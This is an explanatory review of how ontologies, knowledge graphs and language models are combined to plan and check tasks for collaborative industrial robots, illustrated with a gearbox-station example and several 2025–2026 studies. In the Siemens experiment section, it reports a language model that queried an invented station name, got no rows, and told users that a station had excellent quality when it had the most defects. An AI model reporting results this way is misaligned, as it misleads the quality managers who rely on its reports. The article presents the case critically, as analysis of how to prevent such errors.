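# Ontology-grounded language models for collaborative robots in industry: decisions, human control and safety assessment

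## Collaborative robots, ontologies and language models

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot arm that works in an application where a person may share its workspace while it runs. A conventional industrial robot works behind a locked gate, or behind a laser scanner that stops it when somebody comes close. Cobots are lighter, carry less and move more slowly. They load machine tools, weld, pick parts out of bins, stack boxes on pallets and fit components together. They are still a minority of factory robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *How robots work alongside humans* reports that they made up 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots that factories installed in 2023. Many of those cobots work in set-ups with no direct contact with people. The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that installations of industrial robots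 of all kinds passed 600,000 in 2025.

The federation's paper on cobots adds that they mostly need no extra safety measures on the factory floor. This understates the risk, because an arm that is harmless with an empty gripper can still hurt somebody when it is holding a screwdriver bit.

Such an arm traditionally runs a fixed program, which lists positions, gripper commands and waiting points. If the same housing arrives at the same spot ten thousand times, a fixed program is hard to improve on. If the next batch is forty units with a different cover, somebody has to teach new positions, change the tool, look up the torque, reorder the steps and test the program, all for forty units. Cobots make part of this easier, because a worker can often guide the arm to a new position by hand. But this does not change the program's logic, including who does what. In *Deploying OWL ontologies for semantic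 mediation of mixed-reality interactions*, David, Coatanéa and Lobov (2023) criticize most research on human–robot assembly for still fixing the roles in advance, which poorly suits plants that make many product variants. In their own system, tried on a real diesel engine, worker and robot settle at run time who takes which task. The arm's movements were still pre-defined, and the ontology did not cover path planning or collision avoidance.

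In an invented but ordinary example, a worker and a robot arm share one bench at a gearbox station. They place a cover plate on a housing that arrives with its gears already inside, then fasten the plate with six hex-head screws. The plant makes two variants, A and B, in batches of a few dozen, and plates for both lie on a rack behind the arm. The worker and the robot can each fetch plates and drive screws.

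### A small ontology for the gearbox station

In computing, an ontology is a machine-readable statement of which kinds of things exist in a domain, how they relate and which rules hold between them. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. The *OCRA* paper (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2022), which presents an ontology for collaborative robots, lists the usual components of an ontology: individuals (the particular things), classes (the kinds), relations, functions, and axioms (statements that are true in the domain).

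Four classes will do for a start at the gearbox station: Worker, Robot, Screw and Tool. Three relations connect them. *Requires* links a screw to the tool that fits it, *holds* links a robot or a worker to whatever is in the gripper or the hand, and *isNear* links a worker to a robot. The individuals are worker_1, arm_1, screw_1 to screw_6 and driver_1, the only driver on the bench that fits. Now add one rule. If a screw *s* requires a tool *t*, a robot *r* holds that tool, and a worker *w* is near that robot, then the robot waits for that worker's go-ahead:

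requires(s, t) ∧ holds(r, t) ∧ isNear(w, r) → waitsFor(r, w)

Suppose that at some moment these three facts are on record:

```
screw_1   requires  driver_1
arm_1     holds     driver_1
worker_1  isNear    arm_1
```

A reasoner is a program that derives new facts from stated facts and rules. Here it substitutes screw_1 for *s*, driver_1 for *t* and so on, finds that all three conditions hold, and derives the new fact arm_1 waitsFor worker_1. Anyone can trace this result back to the facts and the rule that produced it.

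*Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026), by three researchers at Bosch, sketches an ontology for screw fastening. A small Phillips screw requires a Phillips driver, the robot may tighten the screw only if the threads match, and the maximum torque comes from a table of thread sizes and materials (0.6 newton-meters in their example). Every fact includes its source. The thread size of the hole comes from the design drawing, with confidence 1.00, while the thread size of the screw comes from a vision model's reading of a camera image, with confidence 0.70. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments, but its example reveals a weakness in this kind of system. If the reasoner treats the vision model's reading as certain and the reading is wrong, it can apply every rule correctly and still approve a screw that doesn't fit.

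Missing facts can cause subtler errors. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (Ławrynowicz, 2023) gives the example of a table of foods and allergens that lists soya but not gluten for soy sauce. A database query for gluten-free foods returns soy sauce, because an ordinary database treats missing facts as false. A reasoner for OWL, the Web Ontology Language in which most ontologies are written, does not return it because it treats missing facts as unknown.

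Suppose a carton blocks the bench camera and no *isNear* fact arrives. The reasoner does not infer that the worker has left, but it also cannot derive *waitsFor*, because one of the rule's conditions is missing. A control program that treats the absence of *waitsFor* as permission to proceed is making the database's assumption that a missing fact is false, and the driver may start turning with a hand under it. A better rule would allow tightening only when there is a positive fact that the worker is clear. Even that rule would not be a safety function, which is a machine function whose failure immediately raises the risk of injury.

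Speed is a further limit. A reasoner using a rich logic may never return an answer, so Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues wrote their ontology twice, once in full and once in a simpler, decidable form of OWL for use on a running robot. Decidability guarantees that the reasoner will eventually answer, but not that it will do so within the few milliseconds that motion control allows.

### Taxonomies, database schemas and knowledge graphs

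Engineers often use the word "ontology" for simpler structures, such as taxonomies. A taxonomy records only a hierarchy of kinds: a hex screw is a screw, and a screw is a fastener. It can't record that a screw *requires* a particular tool, so a robot can't infer from it which tool to pick up.

A database schema fixes which tables and columns exist. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary tourist board that sets up a table of events with columns for name, venue, type, start and end, and then has to record events with two names, several venues or no date yet. Each of these cases means remodeling the table and reloading the data. A schema at the gearbox station could reject a screw record that lacks a torque value, but it could not by itself infer that the arm has to wait.

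A knowledge graph stores facts about particular things as linked triples of subject, relation and object. The three lines above are a very small one. Hogan and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is still disputed, but they distinguish simple statements from general ones. "Santiago is the capital of Chile" is a simple statement and fits in a graph as one link. "All capitals are cities" applies to every capital and needs an ontology or a rule. Together, the two statements imply that Santiago is a city. In practice, the ontology and the graph are often in the same file, and people use the names loosely. At the station, the ontology changes when the product or the rules change, while the graph changes every time somebody picks up the driver.

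### What a language model adds and what it lacks

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces text, including plans, code and calls to other software. With an LLM at the station, a worker can tell the robot "pass me the cover plate and tighten it" instead of looking for the right program on a tablet.

Taken literally, the instruction to tighten the plate is slightly wrong, because people tighten the screws that hold it. A planner that accepts only exact commands would find no action for tightening a plate and stop. A language model will normally interpret the sentence as the worker meant it and add the step the worker left out, which is setting the plate on the housing. Ontology builders have never managed to write down this kind of common sense in full. Language models can also help with explanation. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large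 language models* (2026) used a language model to reword explanations that a robot had derived from an ontology in an industrial setting. The reworded explanations were clearer and shorter, with their content intact, but the paper left trials with users for later.

A language model's training text does not contain the identifiers on a particular plant's rack, and it cannot contain what is currently on the bench. A stronger model does not solve this, because the information was never there to learn. Without it, the model may hallucinate, that is, produce fluent output that is false or refers to something that does not exist, such as a plate_03 that the plant never had or a torque value that belongs to another gearbox. *Extracting Semantics* (2026) points out that the model may also propose a plan that the robot is physically unable to carry out. Even if the model has produced a thousand good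 plans, there is no guarantee that the next one will be good.

Grounding means tying a model's words to identified things, current facts and permitted actions in a particular plant. The term is older than language models. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the "symbol grounding problem" as the gap between abstract symbols and neural networks, which process only numbers. They also give the usual argument for combining symbolic and learned systems, which is that symbolic reasoning is sound but brittle when information is incomplete, while learned systems handle noise but offer little explicit reasoning that a person could inspect.

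### Four ways of joining them

The simplest way is to put facts from the ontology and the graph into the model's input. Before the model receives "pass me the cover plate and tighten it", a program looks up the station's records and adds that the current order is for variant B, that plate_B_07 is on the rack, that arm_1 holds nothing and that the cover screws require driver_1. The model can then name the right plate without guessing.

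This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant text or graph facts and places them in the model's input before it answers. In the plain version, described in *Automatic Ontology Construction Using LLMs as an External Layer of Memory* (Salovsky and Gorshkova, 2026), a program cuts documents into pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers and fetches the pieces most similar to the question. Those pieces may well leave out the relation that matters, whereas a graph query follows the *requires* link from the screw to its driver. The facts can also come from sources other than an ontology. *SHRIMP* (2026), for example, gives its model the robot's configuration, the list of available actions and the positions of all objects in the scene. In either case, nothing forces the model's output to match the facts in its input, so it can still write plate_A.

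A stricter arrangement, constrained decoding, limits what the model can output. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each from a list of possible tokens and their probabilities. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), software works out at each step which tokens a formal grammar allows next and masks all the others before the model chooses. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) likewise gives zero probability to any token from which no valid plan could follow. So once the model has written "pick(", it can continue only with the identifier of a real part, which rules out plate_03.

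How much this helps depends on what the constraint covers. The grammar in *VLMs are Native Action Models* constrains only the form of a command and leaves its meaning, such as a sensible gripper range, to the written instructions. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) goes further by restricting the model to actions whose preconditions hold in the current state, which the program updates after each choice. The model could then not choose to tighten screw_1 until the plate is on the housing and the arm holds driver_1. But a permitted plan can still be wrong. For example, it could use plate_A, which exists and which the arm can lift, when the order is for B.

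Alternatively, the model writes a plan freely and the ontology checks it before anything moves. Suppose the plan is to pick plate_B_07, hand it to worker_1 and tighten screw_1 to screw_6. The third step fails the check because the arm has not picked up driver_1 and nobody has yet set the plate on the housing. The checker's feedback matters as much as its verdict. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker with three outcomes. A safe plan goes ahead. An unsafe plan returns to the model with the chain of facts and rules that made it unsafe, and the model repairs it. If the checker cannot determine whether a plan is safe, it sends the user a question, which is the sensible response to the carton in front of the camera. On a set of household tasks, this combination let no hazardous action through, met 77.3% of the goal conditions and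 needed 1.1 rounds of correction on average. It was not tested in factories, and a checker of this sort catches only hazards covered by a written rule. Some checks need geometry more than logic. *SHRIMP*, for example, computes where the gripper and the object should be at each step and corrects a grasp that would miss.

The last way is the reverse, with the model helping to write the ontology. Before the station runs, a model reads the assembly manual and drafts the entries that the instruction will depend on: six screws fasten each cover plate, each screw requires a hex driver, the plate goes on before the screws. An engineer accepts or corrects them. The drafts can be good. In *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, clearly outperformed novice ontology engineers, though it made some recurring mistakes and its results varied in quality.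 Wu and colleagues had their model cite the exact source sentences behind each safety rule it drafted. A human expert then accepted, refined or rejected each rule, and they had 92 approved rules in two days.

That expert is needed because a wrong plan spoils one gearbox, whereas with a wrong rule the checker will pass every plan it tests against that rule until somebody notices.

### Correctness, decision and safety

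Whichever option a plant chooses, its evidence must show separately whether the output is correct, who decides, and whether the cell is safe if the output is wrong.

Correctness at the gearbox station means choosing the right plate, doing the steps in the right order and tightening six screws to the right torque. Researchers can measure it by comparing plans with known answers, and most published figures come from such comparisons.

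Authority concerns who makes the decision. Even a perfect plan may need the worker's consent before the driver starts turning next to the worker's fingers, and an attentive worker can stop a bad plan before it does harm. But having a person in the loop does not always improve the result. Scaraggi and colleagues cite a large review by Vaccaro and others, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones.

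A safety assessment should assume that every earlier safeguard has failed. Suppose the model named the wrong plate, the ontology had no rule against it, the worker approved it without checking carefully, and the arm is now swinging a metal plate toward the place where the worker is leaning. Limits on the arm's speed and force can still reduce the injury, as can a stop that works regardless of the plan. Wu and colleagues report that zero hazardous actions got past a checker, but that count doesn't measure this physical protection and would still be zero if the gripper dropped the plate.

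## A published guide to choosing between an ontology and a language model

The four arrangements above assume that a plant has both an ontology and a language model, but many plants have neither and must decide which is worth paying for. Oyekan, Turner and colleagues (2025) offer guidance on that decision in *Applying Ontologies and Knowledge Augmented Large Language Models to Industrial Automation*. They object that earlier work recommends language models for manufacturing regardless of the sector or the computers a company owns. As alternatives, they consider ontologies and knowledge graphs, which they treat as one technology, and older text-processing programs that label nouns and verbs and search documents for keywords.

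They wrote the guide for "Industry 5.0", a term from European industrial policy. The older term, "Industry 4.0", originated in Germany in 2011 and came to mean factories full of connected sensors, data and software. In the European Commission policy brief *Industry 5.0* (2021), Breque, De Nul and Petridis argued that Industry 4.0 had drifted toward efficiency and away from its social aims. They proposed human-centricity, sustainability and resilience as priorities to complement it. IndustriAll Europe's *From Industry 4.0 to Industry 5.0* (2024), a brief from the European industrial trade unions, describes Industry 5.0 as resting on the same digital technologies as Industry 4.0.

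Human-centricity is the priority that matters most for a cobot cell. The European Commission brief calls for technology that adapts to the worker, for workers to help design the robots and AI they will use, and for every worker to be able to get an explanation of an algorithmic decision. IndustriAll Europe also wants workers to take part in decisions, and warns of job polarization and more surveillance. The brief is not law, and the idea is still loosely defined. The European Commission's *Industry 5.0* web page calls it a "forward-looking vision", and the tool for companies to assess themselves against it was still a prototype in March 2026.

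### Counting the sectors behind a product

Oyekan and colleagues base the choice between an ontology and a language model on how many other sectors or disciplines a product depends on between design and manufacture. People have to build an ontology largely by hand, and the work grows with every domain they add. Merging ontologies from different domains is still a research problem. A language model has already been trained on text from all of these domains, so beyond some number of domains, writing the knowledge down by hand is no longer worthwhile.

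Below that point, Oyekan and colleagues prefer ontologies and knowledge graphs, because people can inspect them and they run on modest computers. They give the same advice to companies short of money or computing power. They admit that ontologies are brittle and contain only what their designers thought of.

To see which sectors depend most on others, they drew up a matrix of thirteen sectors, including machinery, cars, furniture and food. They scored each sector's dependence on each of the others from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and added up the scores. Car making scored medium to high for dependence on most other sectors, and textiles scored low to medium. They list a June 2024 report on US international trade as their data source but do not explain how they converted its figures into scores, so another team could easily score the same sectors differently.

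### A chair workshop and a car conversion plant

For example, a workshop that makes wooden chairs to order needs expertise nearly all in woodworking and furniture design, and it buys mostly power tools from other sectors. By the criterion, it should use an ontology. An engineer could list the woods, joints and drill bits, add a rule that oak needs a pilot hole before a screw goes in, and run the result on an ordinary computer.

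A plant that buys used gasoline cars and converts them to electric drive needs knowledge of engines, batteries, power electronics, software, metal brackets and vehicle law, and the next car may be a model that nobody there has opened before. No one will write all of that down before the first car arrives, so here the criterion favors a language model. Oyekan and colleagues are especially interested in such plants. They want regional factories to restore used products to near-new condition, partly as a buffer for when supply chains fail.

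The advice for the conversion plant is sensible. I would be less sure about the workshop if its customers all wanted different chairs, because the criterion is the number of fields of knowledge a product draws on, regardless of how often the product changes. Furniture makers automate little, as the guide notes, because programming a robot for a handful of pieces does not pay. A worker who could tell the arm "the same as yesterday's, but four centimeters taller" would save much of that programming.

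It also gives an odd answer for the gearbox station. It would recommend a language model, because gearboxes belong to car making or machinery, and both depend heavily on other sectors. But the arm only needs information about two kinds of plate, six screws and one driver, and four classes and three relations were a fair start on describing them. We can infer little about how much information one station needs from the supply chain behind a gearbox. Oyekan and colleagues sometimes write about sectors and sometimes about tasks, and their reasoning works much better for tasks.

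### What the experiment can support

In the guide's experiment, Oyekan and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives and was not trained to follow instructions. They compared it with WordNet, a general-purpose graph of English words and their definitions, and with a keyword search through more than 80 research papers for each domain. Each method had to produce instructions for making a cotton T-shirt from fiber, assembling a mainframe from disks and keyboards, and converting a gasoline car to electric drive.

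On a virtual machine with two processor cores and no graphics processor, GPT-2 took between 37 and 433 seconds to answer, while WordNet took at most 10 seconds. These times are now out of date and are not a reason for a plant to reject a current model.

The quality scores are more of a problem. They measured how closely a text resembled the research papers, whether it used connecting words such as "however", and how usable the researchers judged it to be as instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-2 did comparatively well on the car conversion, WordNet on the mainframe, and the keyword search on the T-shirt. This roughly fits the theory that language models become more useful as more domains are involved. But each domain had only one task, and none of the scores measured whether the text was true.

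WordNet received 0.8 for a text on mainframes that defined "occupying" a room as a military conquest. One GPT-2 text received full marks even though it said the car conversion "can be performed in a matter of minutes" using a high-voltage battery pack. Another received full marks even though it required the car's electrical system to comply with Part 383 of the US transport regulations, which covers commercial driver's licenses.

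That last answer weakens one of the guide's main arguments for language models, that GPT-2's output mentioned regulations nobody had asked about. An engineer can treat such a mention as a reminder to look up the actual rule, but a robot should not act on it. Oyekan and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell which laws a model has learned.

A current model would do far better on all three tasks, so this experiment understates the case for language models. The main reasons to use an ontology are now its traceable reasoning and its facts about the particular plant, and speed is no longer much of a factor.

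### The Large Knowledge Language Model

Despite framing the matter as a choice, Oyekan and colleagues end by proposing a combination, the Large Knowledge Language Model. It would work as follows:

1. A person defines the task and adds an ontology for it, drawing on published knowledge graphs.
2. The person fills a library with supporting documents, such as manuals, how-to pages and legislation.
3. A text-processing program extracts the relevant passages, and a small language model summarizes them.
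4. Templates shape the summary into instructions that a person can read and that suit the robot's body.
5. A task and motion planner turns the instructions into robot actions.
6. Before the robot starts, a vision system checks that all the parts are there and reports back to the person.

A plant could choose between two summarizing models, T5 and BART, to suit its computers. T5 takes up 0.24 gigabytes and BART 1.63. In a preliminary trial on a 63-word text, T5 took 3.24 seconds and BART 11.36.

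The main attraction is that anybody can open the library and see which documents the robot is working from. The system is mostly retrieval-augmented generation with a motion planner behind it, and it shares that method's weakness. Suppose the gearbox manual warns against tightening any screw until the plate is fully seated, and the summarizer drops the warning. The vision system would still find a plate, six screws and a driver, and report that everything was there. A program could catch the mistake by checking the finished instructions against an ontology, but Oyekan and colleagues list the ontology among the inputs and describe no such check.

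One of the designs that Oyekan and colleagues build on does include human review. In *A Unified Industrial Large Knowledge Model Framework in Industry 4.0*, Lee and Su (2023) proposed a similar library that also holds sensor readings and machine logs. They would further train a language model on the company's own documents and have subject experts evaluate and refine its solutions. Safety is one of their six design principles. Lee and Su present their framework without testing it, and Oyekan and colleagues leave testing to future work.

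### Severity and authority

The number of sectors a product depends on has little to do with how much harm a wrong decision can do. In the chair workshop, an arm might pass boards to a worker at a table saw. The knowledge involved is simple, but a badly timed move could cut off the worker's finger. In the conversion plant, applying the criterion would mean using a language model to decide both which seat fabric matches the old one and whether the battery is disconnected. A wrong answer about the fabric means reordering some of it, while a wrong answer about the battery could kill somebody.

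Oyekan and colleagues discuss safety, noting that an ontology can include health and safety rules, that language models hallucinate, and that the rules for products and workplaces differ between countries. But their guide does not make any of these points a step in the choice, so a plant could follow all of it without considering what happens if the output is wrong.

The guide also has little about who should have authority over decisions. People in its future factories prompt the model, make sure that the robots have the right instructions and materials, do the work that needs dexterity, and judge the condition of used parts. This divides the work by ability but doesn't settle which decisions a person should keep even if the machine is usually right, and the guide has no rules for approval. That is a strange gap in a guide to Industry 5.0, given the Commission brief's demand that workers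 can get an explanation. If the arm stops and the worker asks why, an ontology can supply the fact and the rule that stopped it, while a language model can supply a plausible explanation that may not be the real one.

Ayyildiz, Karaca and colleagues (2025) start instead from the new safety risks of people and robots working side by side. *Smart Risk Assessment and Adaptive Control Strategy Selection for Human–Robot Collaboration* proposes a framework that weighs several criteria. The two approaches could be combined by addressing risk first. Before anyone touches the battery, a technician would measure the voltage and sign off that the pack is disconnected, whichever software drafted the plan. The choice of tool for the rest of the job could then depend on the number of domains.

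### What published industrial agents do

The guide covers what plants should use, while *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a German engineering committee on industrial agents, covers what researchers have built so far. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. To count as an agent in the survey, a system had to act with some autonomy in an industrial setting, with a foundation model central to its decisions, so software that only generated text did not qualify.

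The committee searched four databases on September 8, 2025 and found 2,341 different publications. A language model scored the titles and abstracts for relevance. The researchers set its threshold using samples they had labeled by hand, checked some of the rejected publications, and read the remaining candidates in full. They kept 88, nearly all from 2024 and 2025.

User assistance was a purpose in 71 of the 88 publications, process optimization in 37 and monitoring in 36. Only 15 had planning as a purpose, although planning was the largest category in an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents. Henkel and colleagues suggest that hallucinations and unstable output may partly explain the low number. They list only three publications under robot manipulation and human–robot collaboration, so the survey contains very little about stations like the gearbox bench.

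They graded maturity on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles to operational use:

| Readiness level | Stage | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Research | 14 (15.9%) |
| 4–6 | Laboratory validation to demonstration | 66 (75.0%) |
| 7–9 | Deployment | 8 (9.1%) |

These figures probably understate what factories are using now, because companies often keep working systems confidential, the search is more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since. On the other hand, the committee often had to infer a system's readiness from how its developers had evaluated it, and it accepted claims of "real-time" operation without checking them.

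The most common limitation in the publications was weak evidence that a system would work outside its test setting, with 44 of 308 mentions. Hallucination and instability had 33 mentions. Human oversight came up in only 7 of 98 suggestions for future work. Henkel and colleagues caution that a problem can be decisive for deployment even if few papers mention it. The dependency criterion misses this same distinction between frequency and severity.

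The survey does not test that criterion, since it groups systems by application and not by how many sectors are involved in a product. A better approach, which Henkel and colleagues propose in the survey, is to split a job into subtasks and ask which of them benefit from a foundation model, because conventional algorithms remain better at well-defined computations such as scheduling and path planning. At the gearbox station, the language model would interpret "pass me the cover plate and tighten it", a graph query would find plate_B_07, and an ordinary motion planner would compute how to move it to the bench.

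## A Siemens experiment on invented equipment names

A graph query can find plate_B_07 only if it refers to something the graph contains. A language model that writes the query may invent the names it uses. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes such a case from Siemens Digital Industries Software, in which Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, could call twelve software functions to look up production data for a simulated aircraft parts line.

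A user asked for trends in non-conformances (parts or processes that fail a requirement) at the bonding station. The model called a suitable function but gave the station as BOND-1. The line's stations are named S1 to S6, and bonding happens at S4. The database returned no rows for BOND-1. The model treated the empty result as an absence of failures and reported excellent quality at the bonding station, which had the highest rate of non-conformances on the line that week.

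As with the soy sauce in the allergen table, the system treated missing data as a negative answer. The error was in the query behind the report, where few quality managers would look, rather than in a doubtful statement they could check.

### Checking names before the query runs

Chethan's remedy starts with a Python module that describes the plant. It has 700 to 770 lines and 45 named entries, which cover subjects such as stations, products, suppliers, failure codes, shifts and operators' certificates. The entries refer to each other, so that each failure code belongs to a station and each product has a route through the stations. If an entry is missing, the module does not load.

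Every call that names something in the plant then goes through three operations:

1. *Resolve* looks up the name. S4 leads to the record for the bonding station. BOND-1 leads to an error message that lists the valid names, and the call never reaches the database. The model can then try again with S4.
2. *Contextualize* collects what the file links to that record, such as failure codes, regulations and neighboring stations. The software uses this to build the query. For example, a question about output at S4 in the aircraft plant also draws on certification records.
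3. *Annotate* attaches this context and the version of the plant file to the result, so that a later reader can tell whether the result is out of date.

All three operations and any other AI agents that take part use one fixed version of the file throughout a conversation. This matters because the same name can mean different things. S4 is the bonding station in the aircraft plant but the tablet press in Chethan's pharmaceutical plant.

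A cobot cell would need this too. If an engineer renumbered the rack after the model had made its plan, plate_B_07 could refer to a different plate. But the cell can't freeze facts that change every few seconds, such as who is holding the driver. An urgent change, such as withdrawing a faulty driver from use, should end the session immediately.

### Lookups instead of a reasoner

Chethan calls the plant file an ontology, but it contains no axioms from which a reasoner could derive new facts. Chethan argues that the software mostly needs to check whether a name is on the list. A lookup does this almost instantly, even with 10,000 names, and engineers can write the file without learning OWL.

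The system misses any conclusion that nobody has written down. Suppose S4 requires a certificate that an operator lacks. A reasoner with the right axiom would conclude that the operator can't work there. The plant file only contains the two facts, so a programmer has to write a check that combines them. A reasoner could also find contradictions in the file.

At the gearbox station, lookups would confirm that arm_1, driver_1 and worker_1 exist, but they would not derive that arm_1 has to wait for worker_1, which takes three facts and a rule. Giving up that inference is reasonable in software that answers questions about production, but much less so in software that directs a robot. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the options between lookup and inference. It turns a formal ontology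 into functions that check the ontology's constraints at every call, though it tests this on extracting data from chemistry papers.

### What the 72 queries measured

Chethan modeled six sites: aircraft parts, pharmaceuticals, cars, electronics, food and beverages, and a warehouse. A simulator generated 30 days of data for each, and the model answered twelve questions per site, one for each function. The function definitions listed the valid names in one condition and accepted any text in the other.

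| Condition | Correct result | Empty result | Invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid names listed | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Any text accepted | 14 | 27 | 31 |

The model invented a name in 43% of the unconstrained queries overall, and in between 33% and 50% at each site. Chethan's companion paper, *Template-as-Ontology* (2026), sorts the 31 inventions by type. Eighteen were plausible synonyms, such as CNC-Bay-1 for S1, and nine were generic factory names, such as Line-1. The other four imitated the site's codes, such as BOND-VOID-002 where the real code was BND-VOID-001.

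The unconstrained model behind the 43% never received a list of valid names, and nobody could guess that a bonding station is called S4. Of the 14 correct results, 11 came from functions that did not need a name. In the other 3, the model reused a name from a previous site, which was possible because one conversation covered all six sites. The experiment measured what a model does when it lacks the information, which is to guess without marking its answers as guesses.

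The number of queries with invented names is also unclear. The table lists the 27 empty results separately from the invented names, but the companion paper attributes all 27 to invented names. Either the model invented names in 58 of 72 queries (81%), or the two groups overlap and the outcomes of 27 queries are missing.

The result of zero invented names is more reliable because the software rejects any name not on the list, whichever model proposes it. That result does not depend on the 72 trials, which alone could not rule out an error rate of a few percent.

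Chethan admits that a plain list of allowed values would probably have removed most of the errors. Such a list is a syntactic constraint, which limits the form of a call regardless of what the values mean. A semantic constraint depends on what the values mean in the plant, for example that S4 is for bonding, that its operators need a certificate and that its typical defects include gaps in the glue. Semantic constraints are the reason to build an ontology instead of a simpler list, but the experiment did not measure their effect, which Chethan assessed informally.

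The paper lists other limits. The experiment did not compare the ontology with retrieval-augmented generation, giving the model a few valid names as examples, or training it further. It used one model and only simulated data. Five of the six sites had six stations and the other had 14, while real factories can have thousands of pieces of equipment. The questions were ordinary and had clear answers. The agent only answered questions and did not move any robots.

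### Evidence from a real plant and newer models

Joo and Kim (2026) supply part of the missing comparison in *Narrow and Deep*. They gave four open-weight models nine tasks that involved interpreting displays and diagnosing past incidents from an air-handling plant at their own institute, the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Plants of this kind keep industrial rooms very dry. The models scored 0.777 on average, where 1 is roughly full marks, when their input included a text drawn from the plant's ontology. With a search function over the plant's documents instead, they averaged 0.597.

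The documents contained more than the ontology text, but the models called the search function in only 21 of 108 trials, so this result does not show that the documents were worse. A system that always retrieves from them before the model answers might do better.

Joo and Kim also tested how much the names alone contribute. Each task had a tempting misjudgment, and the share of trials in which the models avoided it rose by 54.6 percentage points when names and units replaced raw controller addresses. Adding the ontology text raised it by another 19.8 points. So Chethan is probably right that names account for most of the improvement, but the rest of the ontology made a substantial difference too.

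Showing a model the right names may not be enough. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of functions in which the correct one had an unfamiliar name. In four recent strong models, the rate of choosing a wrong or nonexistent function rose from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%. Without the list, the models tested tended to produce the same function name repeatedly, and errors were most common where this habit was strong and the list contradicted it. The study tested function names rather than station names, but BOND-1 looks like the same kind of habit. A plant should therefore enforce its list rather than only put it in the prompt.

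### The cost of writing and updating the plant file

Chethan estimates that a plant file takes four to eight hours to write once the facts are known, plus one to three days of research into the industry. This is how long the format's designer needed for small, imaginary plants. The format grew from 30 entries to 45 as the software turned out to need more.

A real factory will take longer because somebody has to find out which names are in use, including those a former employee gave to a controller years ago, and two departments may define "cycle time" differently. Many modern machines already publish their equipment names through a standard called OPC UA. Chethan suggests filling the file with those names but has not built this.

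The file then has to stay current, because an outdated list can block correct names as well as invented ones. In the companion paper, Chethan describes switching the software from the aircraft plant to the pharmaceutical one. The software had kept a copy of the old list of failure codes, so it rejected three codes that were valid in the new plant.

Updating the ontology also means adding what people learn. At the Korean plant, operators record incidents in a journal, and some of the lessons go into the ontology. For one past fault, Joo and Kim removed the lesson from the models' input but left the journal entry where the models could search for it. The average score fell from 0.885 to 0.642 because the models seldom searched for it.

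### From queries to robot commands

In *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*, Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026) apply a similar check to spoken-style robot commands, where an error results in a wrong arm movement rather than a wrong report. Their system has to turn a sentence into one or more frames. A frame is a type of action, such as Bringing, with labeled elements, such as the thing to bring (Theme) and its destination (Goal).

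A small language model, Llama-3-8B with additional training on such commands, writes the frames. A second program then replaces synonyms with standard names and checks each frame against a grammar and a list of actions and permitted elements. Unlike constrained decoding, this check happens after the model has finished writing. If a frame fails, the system sends the model its previous answer with the error message and asks it to try again. If the frame still fails after a limited number of attempts, the system outputs an empty command.

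The researchers used HuRIC, a collection of 656 commands with 16 types of frame, and held back 66 commands for testing. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| Method | Exact match | Valid form, different content | No valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language model alone | 24 | 25 | 17 |
| Grammar alone | 14 | 33 | 19 |
| Both combined | 32 | 18 | 16 |

The combination was the best of the three, but it got only 48.48% of the commands exactly right. The 16 empty outputs are the better kind of failure, since a robot that receives no command can stay still and ask. The 18 failures in the middle column are more worrying because they passed every check.

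Some of these 18 may be harmless differences in wording. Huo and colleagues report that 11 were at least 75% similar to the reference answer. They measured similarity as the number of parts two commands share, divided by the number of distinct parts across the two. But similarity is a poor measure of risk. If two seven-part commands differ only in that one names plate_A and the other plate_B, they share six of eight distinct parts, or 75%, and the robot still fetches the wrong plate.

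The model was small and already old in 2026, so a current one should do much better. The data are a more lasting problem, because HuRIC consists of commands to a household robot, such as to put a laptop on a couch. Huo and colleagues want to build an industrial dataset. The method's accuracy in a factory will remain unknown until someone tests it on such data.

### Valid commands that are wrong or dangerous

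Better models make fewer such mistakes, but a check on form can't catch the ones that remain. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks and found that constrained decoding made every output valid. In one task, a model had to search the web and then send an email. With or without the constraint, it wrote only the search, because a single call satisfied the format. At the gearbox station, the equivalent is a command that fetches the cover plate but not the six screws.

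*Meta-Ctrl* reports results for a small model on simulated household tasks. When the model's only constraint was to use well-formed commands, its plans ran without error 97.3% of the time but achieved the goal 1.4% of the time, mostly because it chose short plans that did nothing useful. Adding rules about preconditions, order and goals raised the success rate to 90.4%.

With a robot, an invented name is often less dangerous than a real name used in the wrong command or at the wrong time. If the model names plate_03, which does not exist, the arm has no position to move to and stays still. If it names a real plate of the wrong variant, the arm fetches it. A command to tighten screw_3 while the worker is still pressing the plate into place is more dangerous. The screw is real, the driver fits and the grammar allows the action. The danger comes only from the position of the worker's fingers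 at that moment, which neither the list nor the grammar records.

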